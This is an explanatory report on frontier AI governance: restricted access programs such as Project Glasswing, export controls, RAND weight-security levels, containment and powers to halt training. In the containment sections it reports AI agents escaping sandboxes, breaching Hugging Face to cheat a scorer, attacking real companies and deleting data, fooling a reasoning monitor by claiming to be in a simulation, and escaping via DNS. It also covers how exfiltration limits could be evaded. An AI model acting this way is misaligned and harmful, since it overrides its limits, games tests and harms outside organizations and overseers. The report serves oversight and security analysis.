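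## Restricting who may use or obtain powerful AI models

When tests show that a model is dangerous, or cannot rule out that it is, its developer can still let some people use it. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and adds more as it learns about the risks. Under trusted access, the developer releases the model, or only its riskier functions, to vetted users. Bostrom observed that limits on access work when a technology needs something rare. A frontier model needs its weights, which are rare because few organizations can train a comparable set.

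### From internal use to open weights

| Who has access | What the developer can still withdraw | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | All use of the model | Anything the model has already done on outside systems |
| Vetted partners | A partner's access, or the whole program | Software flaws, code and advice that partners already have |
| Anyone who passes an identity check | Individual accounts, though a banned user may return under another name | Whatever users have saved |
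| The public, with filters on dangerous requests | Any account or function, or the whole model | Answers to requests that the filters missed |
| Anyone, through open weights | Future versions and support | The model itself |

A model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents unless the developer publishes them or somebody steals them. Every request passes through those computers, so the developer can log it, refuse it or close the user's account. Cutting off someone who misuses the model helps more against some dangers than others. A hacker has to attack the next target without the model, but someone who has saved working instructions for making a pathogen may never need it again.

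A license for open weights can forbid misuse, but the developer cannot see what people do on their own machines, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The hardware needed to run a large model is a modest obstacle to misuse. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so it needs at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own such a machine, but many companies rent them out, which is one reason some governments want to track the chips.

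A developer can also offer one model at two levels of access. According to the mythos.one user guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public, and it declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted defenders and researchers. This arrangement restricts ordinary customers little, but anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards gains much of the capability that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

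### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a stricter arrangement for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that by April 2026 had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". It therefore kept the model off the market and first gave it to organizations that could repair important software, in a program called Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026).

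Project Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use the model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defense, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. Particle's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups. WaveSpeed (2026), a software vendor, looked for a sign-up page and found that access was by invitation only.

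The program grew in June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its other access program for security work and created three tiers. Access to the unfiltered models remained limited, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page states that Mythos 5.1 went only to "a small set of vetted organizations".

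### How many flaws defenders fixed

Large companies seem to have used their head start. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot count the flaws that a partner fixes in its own products without disclosing them.

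Outsiders can check the open-source part of the work because Anthropic reports those flaws to the software's maintainers and keeps a public ledger. The security firm VulnCheck analyzed the November 2 ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The breakdown below comes from Poireault's Infosecurity Magazine article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

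| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Total that Anthropic claims | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the valid flaws they knew about. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 findings and the number marked fixed grew by 15.

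The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have published a fix for, whether or not they replied to the report. That raises the share to about 12 per cent. He also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Some maintainers may have had little time, since more than half of the valid entries had appeared in the ledger since early September. Still, 12 per cent is low for a program meant to get flaws fixed before attackers had similar tools.

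There are too few people to check the findings. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving them to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg's curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of its findings are genuine covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms examined, and it counts duplicates as genuine.

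VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws, two of which attackers are known to have used, and concludes that the company exaggerated the danger. But if the restriction worked, one would also expect attackers to have used few of the flaws, because they did not have the model that found them.

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and it doesn't protect users until they install it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), the research institute Epoch AI describes using an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).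 A short deadline would push maintainers to work faster, but it could expose the users of any project that cannot keep up.

### When open models catch up

A head start ends once anyone can download a comparable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that takes, using an index of general ability. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

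Open models lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from between six and ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using a different index. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

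| Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Raschka counts only from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, which leaves out the time when only the developer or its partners could use it. A restricted release therefore gives defenders somewhat longer than his figures suggest. For Glasswing, one can estimate how long defenders had. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing long attacks. Mythos 5 came out in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. The first partners therefore had at most about seven months, from April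 7 to November 4, before anyone could download a model of that class. The ledger with 217 fixes is dated two days before that period ended.

The lag also limits how much protection a developer gains by restricting a model for longer. If open models catch up in six months, restricting a closed model for a year adds little protection over restricting it for six months. Those six months help cybersecurity if defenders use them to install patches. They help less against a pathogen with no vaccine, though governments could use the time to extend DNA screening to suppliers that do not yet do it.

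A restriction also applies only to the developer that imposes it. In the spring of 2026, AISI recorded unusually large jumps in performance on long hacking tasks from two models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Users can remove the filters from an open model, so its developer cannot rely on them. The developer can try to make the model less capable of harm before releasing it, for example by excluding code for cyberattacks and other dangerous material from its training data.

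Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may do little to limit hacking, because hacking draws on the same programming and debugging skills that customers want. The omission is harder to reverse than a filter, but someone with the weights and a collection of attack code could train the model on the missing material. The method may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialized.

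A government could instead forbid developers to publish the weights of the most capable models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have stopped the release of Amazon Ergo's weights, but not those of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of Ergo on Raschka's index. Whether the most capable open models stay available now depends more on the Chinese government than on the US government.

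### The American license requirement for Fable and Mythos

Export controls restrict access by nationality and destination. On June 12, 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The law firm calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to both AI models and access to them.

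Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters (2026), which also saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Anthropic took both models offline, so American customers lost access too. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic said the government's concern about a potential security issue did not justify the order.

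The government reversed itself in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. The exemption covered the organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. On June 30, he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff.

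The episode shows that a government can get a closed model withdrawn worldwide almost at once, which nobody could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The measure was also very blunt, because a company that doesn't check its customers' nationality has to cut off everybody, not only the users the letter named. Those who lost access included defenders, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

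Outsiders have little basis for judging whether the order was necessary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated June 18, called it a significant new use of the department's powers that raised questions for other American developers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Acting this quickly is useful in an emergency, but it gives nobody else a chance to catch a mistake.

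### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) reports that companies could not export, for example, the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or AI agents designed for national defense and critical information systems. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions. At least two existing Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, exceed that size.

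AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing a restricted model abroad but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a Chinese model that runs on servers in China. The American letter was much broader because it treated mere use of a model by a foreigner as an export. China's approach protects the technology from rivals and keeps the foreign revenue but does little to stop a foreign criminal from using the model.

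AsiaOne also reports an exemption for technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and a simpler licensing process for open-source exports. The exemption is practical because a government cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The government could still refuse a license for a new model before its release, after which refusal would have no effect. How often it would do so is unclear, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

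China has not yet issued its final list of controlled AI technologies, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after that date, so the draft has not ended the release of leading open models.

### Trusted partners and fairness

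The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17, while the American restrictions on Fable and Mythos were in force. According to three diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), the leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, which would have exempted those partners from the ban on foreign users.

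The leaders did not adopt the scheme. In their joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, as iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports. Washington lifted the license requirement two weeks later, which left no ban for the scheme to make exceptions to. Foreign organizations still need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos.

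The European leaders argued for sharing partly for defensive reasons. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that both sides benefit if Europeans can safely use the best models, because European and American financial systems are interconnected (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). A flaw in a European bank can cause losses in New York. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) reports that France also worried that its allies would lack the tools to protect energy, water, communications and health networks.

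This argument also applies well beyond the G7. Countries too poor or too distrusted to become partners still have hospitals and power stations to protect, and open-weight models may be the best defensive tools they can get. Mozilla gives examples of other uses that depend on open models, such as speech software for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. But none of these uses needs a model as capable as Mythos, so a limit on only the most dangerous models would not affect them.

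Restricting access also gives power to whoever chooses the users. All 11 of Glasswing's outside launch partners are based in the United States, and they could inspect their own products with a tool that smaller competitors lacked. The partners also run software that much of the world depends on, which is a good reason to start with them. Admitting thousands of organizations at once would have been fairer, but each new member adds employees who might misuse the model or let someone else into their accounts.

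The case for restriction is therefore strongest for a short period while the partners repair widely used software. A bank in Nairobi benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the bank never gets access to Mythos. But no partner is checking the software that the bank's own staff wrote, and attackers can now examine it with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

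## Security standards for AI developers

Limits on access protect people only while the developer has the sole copy of the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or logs, just as a user of an open-weight model can. The theft also defeats any safeguards or user vetting the developer introduced because of test results, and the developer cannot reverse it.

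A thief also avoids the cost of training the model, which is most of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

A stolen model loses much of its value once anyone can download a comparable one. Open models trail those already on sale by a few months, so a thief who steals a model on sale gains a head start of roughly that length. A thief gains more by stealing an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company has anything like it.

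### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, staff training |
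| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and the company's own employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect the weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

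Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. A developer has to protect every route to the model weights, because strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Good software, for example, does not stop a bribed employee. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins.

RAND asks for more layers at the higher levels because it expects some layers to fail. If an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attack in 100, and four would let through one in 10,000. But if all the layers rely on the same login system, and the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it, at least one attack in 100 will succeed, however many layers rely on it.

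RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a top state had made a priority. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

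Attackers have become more capable since then. RAND associated large stocks of undiscovered software flaws with states, but criminals can now search for such flaws with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that met SL3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since is probably no longer safe from the criminals that SL3 is meant to stop.

### What developers claim and what the law requires

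Developers rarely say publicly which level they meet, so Lisa Thiergart had to offer her own estimate in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights. Anthropic gave a partial answer in May 2025, when it announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not state programs that specifically targeted it. That aim corresponds roughly to SL3. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defenses from attackers, but they could state a level and have an outsider confirm it without revealing how they meet it.

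Some security duties are now binding, though neither the European Union nor California prescribes a RAND security level. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for these laws and keeps its older *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks.

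A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its framework, but it has a good deal of freedom to decide what to promise in it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that new legislation increasingly relies on these frameworks to hold developers to account. They assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what each one commits the company to do.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

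The size of a large model makes it slow to steal. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. If the computers that hold it can send out only 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second, copying the model takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. At 1 gigabyte per second, it would take about 17 minutes.

Those 12 days help only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. A thief could also cut the time to about six days by compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, which would reduce the model's quality to some extent, and to about three days by also splitting the weights across two separately limited routes.

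The limit also has to leave room for customer traffic. Suppose a company sends its users a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each. That is 4 terabytes a day, or 46 megabytes per second, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second on the whole company would shut the service down. If the company set the limit high enough for its customers, a thief who disguised the weights as customer traffic, at 1 per cent of the total, could take the whole model in 25 days. A strict limit is more practical on the machines that store the weights, or on research computers that serve no customers.

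RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and did almost no harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit so that an intruder who gains control of the software cannot raise it.

Limiting network traffic does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, or a thief from finding a second copy on a less protected machine. It also does little to protect research ideas, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. And it does not prevent a model from causing harm while it stays where it is, because the commands for a cyberattack may take up only a few kilobytes and would get out in a fraction of a second.

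### Containing the model itself

Developers also have to contain their models, which means keeping the models out of systems they have no permission to use. Containment differs from protection against theft because the possible intruder is the model, which the developer itself is running. The developer often lets the model write and execute code, and switches off some safeguards during tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each AI agent (a copy of a model working alone on a task) ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it let them get software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave messages for one another. Between July 10 and 13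 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how ExploitGym scored its tasks so that they could cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among these. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to fool.

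OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the responders on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of the software service. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, but their leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

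Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, not their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two the next day.

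Eleven days would also have been long enough for a thief copying 1 megabyte per second to take 95 per cent of a one-terabyte model. The agents were after a better score, not weights, but they got far into OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. These research systems seem unlikely to have had the four independent layers that SL4 requires, although OpenAI may have protected its most valuable weights better.

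Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In all four, Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in a test built by an outside partner had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to defeat a barrier to get out.

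The models then acted differently in each incident. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it concluded that the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task.

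Anthropic noticed none of the four incidents while they were happening. It found three in July by searching old transcripts, and the fourth went unnoticed from January until August. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so a simple check for a working internet connection might have prevented all four. That check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the sandboxes had no direct connection but the agents found an indirect one.

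Anthropic also tested whether newer monitoring would have caught its incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation is not a fully independent layer of security.

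### Changes since the summer

Kitson (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, that OpenAI had replaced live internet access in frontier training with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes several layers of isolation around this offline environment. The company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found weaknesses that involved escaping from virtual machines, reaching the internet by new paths and communicating between isolated tasks. Finding these weaknesses in a test is much better than finding them in an incident, but a more capable model may find others.

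OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the plan. Staff can also halt jobs through a central system.

OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to research work, which had lacked many of the safeguards on its public products. Serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, who are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the failure on June 27, when responders saw the problem but let the test continue. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging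 Face. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident.

In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

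Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar changes, including more thorough monitoring, better-protected test environments, and conditions for outside partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The company has also added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise to its pre-release tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Better training has probably reduced the problem, but a developer still cannot rely on the model to stay within bounds if the barriers fail.

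### What stronger security costs

Stronger security slows research. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and had to examine each kind of work separately before restoring it. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring also uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 per cent, of computing power for the models' own work.

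A rival that skipped the monitoring could run 20 per cent more model activity on the same chips. Developers in a close race therefore have a reason to cut back on security, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept it. A binding standard would remove that reason among the companies it covered, but a company in a country without one would still have an advantage.

Security can also reduce outside scrutiny. If a developer allows only a few dozen people near its weights, outside researchers are unlikely to be among them. Even without such a rule, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack was narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13. This excluded the warnings in May and June. The investigators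 also did not assess OpenAI's response or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say the report mentions every important redaction.

The two aims are easier to reconcile if reviewers work at the developer's offices. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to study on its premises, and METR staff now work at Anthropic on company computers. But this favors a few trusted organizations. A university group that wants to test an unreleased model on its own machines will find it harder to get one as security rules tighten.

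At the highest security levels, developers would have to depend on the state. A company cannot easily learn by itself how foreign intelligence services operate, or vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP, therefore proposes a national program in which the White House would spend two to three years coordinating the NSA, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce, and other agencies. The agencies would work on secure hardware, software, staffing and buildings.

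The best argument for such a program is that a developer has little room for caution when another state can steal its lead. If a rival can copy the latest model within days, a developer that delays release for six months of safety work may find the rival using the same model without safeguards. Securing the weights gives the developer room for some of that delay.

A developer that depends on the government for protection is in a weak position to refuse its requests. RAND mostly analyzes theft by foreign states, but it warns that security is much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organizations. The US government has already used a single letter to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, at a time when the company ran its own security. If officials also vetted its engineers and guarded its data centers, they could take control of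 a model without stealing it.

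## Powers to stop training or release

Sometimes a company or a government needs to stop a model altogether, because a test has found a dangerous ability or because the model has got past its barriers. A working power to do this has five parts:

1. A trigger, meaning the event or finding that justifies stopping.
2. Information, so that whoever decides can tell that the trigger has occurred.
3. Authority to give the order, from the law or from a position in the company.
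4. A technical means of halting every copy of the model.
5. A restart rule, which states what has to change before work resumes and who judges whether it has.

A gap in any of them can make the others ineffective. An official with full legal authority can't act on an incident that nobody reports, and an excellent off switch is of little use if the people who control it want to continue.

Training is easier to stop than a released model. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume later and lose mainly time. A released model may have millions of users, including hospitals and power companies that have built it into their work.

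### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes the first pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it looked for signs of misbehavior in smaller runs.

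The second pause followed an escape on September 20. A research model that OpenAI meant to keep offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI had a trigger, the information and the authority to stop the model, but its technical means of doing so did not work.

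OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until October 1. It said it would resume after confirming its fixes and completing more adversarial tests. The model that had escaped would not resume training, and the company planned a new run with better alignment training.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that addresses the failed shutdown. It connects to every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too, so a fault causes an unnecessary halt instead of leaving a model out of control.

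The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the model. In September, about 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert, so even if the switch had worked perfectly, the model would have run for almost 19 minutes, with the switch accounting for about 3 per cent of that time. Now that halting is fast, OpenAI has more to gain from noticing trouble sooner, since it took 11 days to do so in July.

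### Who can overrule a decision to resume

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI says that under its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Executives can therefore overrule the safety advisers, and the board could presumably overrule the executives. The framework gives nobody outside the company a vote. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

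In September the company set reasonable conditions for resuming, but it also judged whether it had met them. It could have asked an outside evaluator such as METR to confirm the fixes before it resumed. That would have made the restart more credible, though it might also have made executives more reluctant to pause.

The other leading developers did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. That claim was not very reassuring, because Anthropic had disclosed less than three weeks earlier that its models had broken into three organizations' systems.

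Companies that slow down together also take a legal risk. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by his Anthropic counterpart, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. TechSpot reports that this has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government order would largely avoid this problem, because companies obeying it would not be making a private agreement to compete less.

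### Duties to report and powers to halt

American state AI laws mostly require developers to disclose information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law lets an official order a developer to stop training or withdraw a model, although California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

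The European Union has gone further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" and make any promises the developer offers binding. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Ignoring a decision carries the same maximum fine as refusing an evaluation.

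Article 93 lets the Commission keep a model off the European market, but it provides no clear way to halt a training run in California or a company's use of an unreleased model. Those were the activities that went wrong at OpenAI in July and September.

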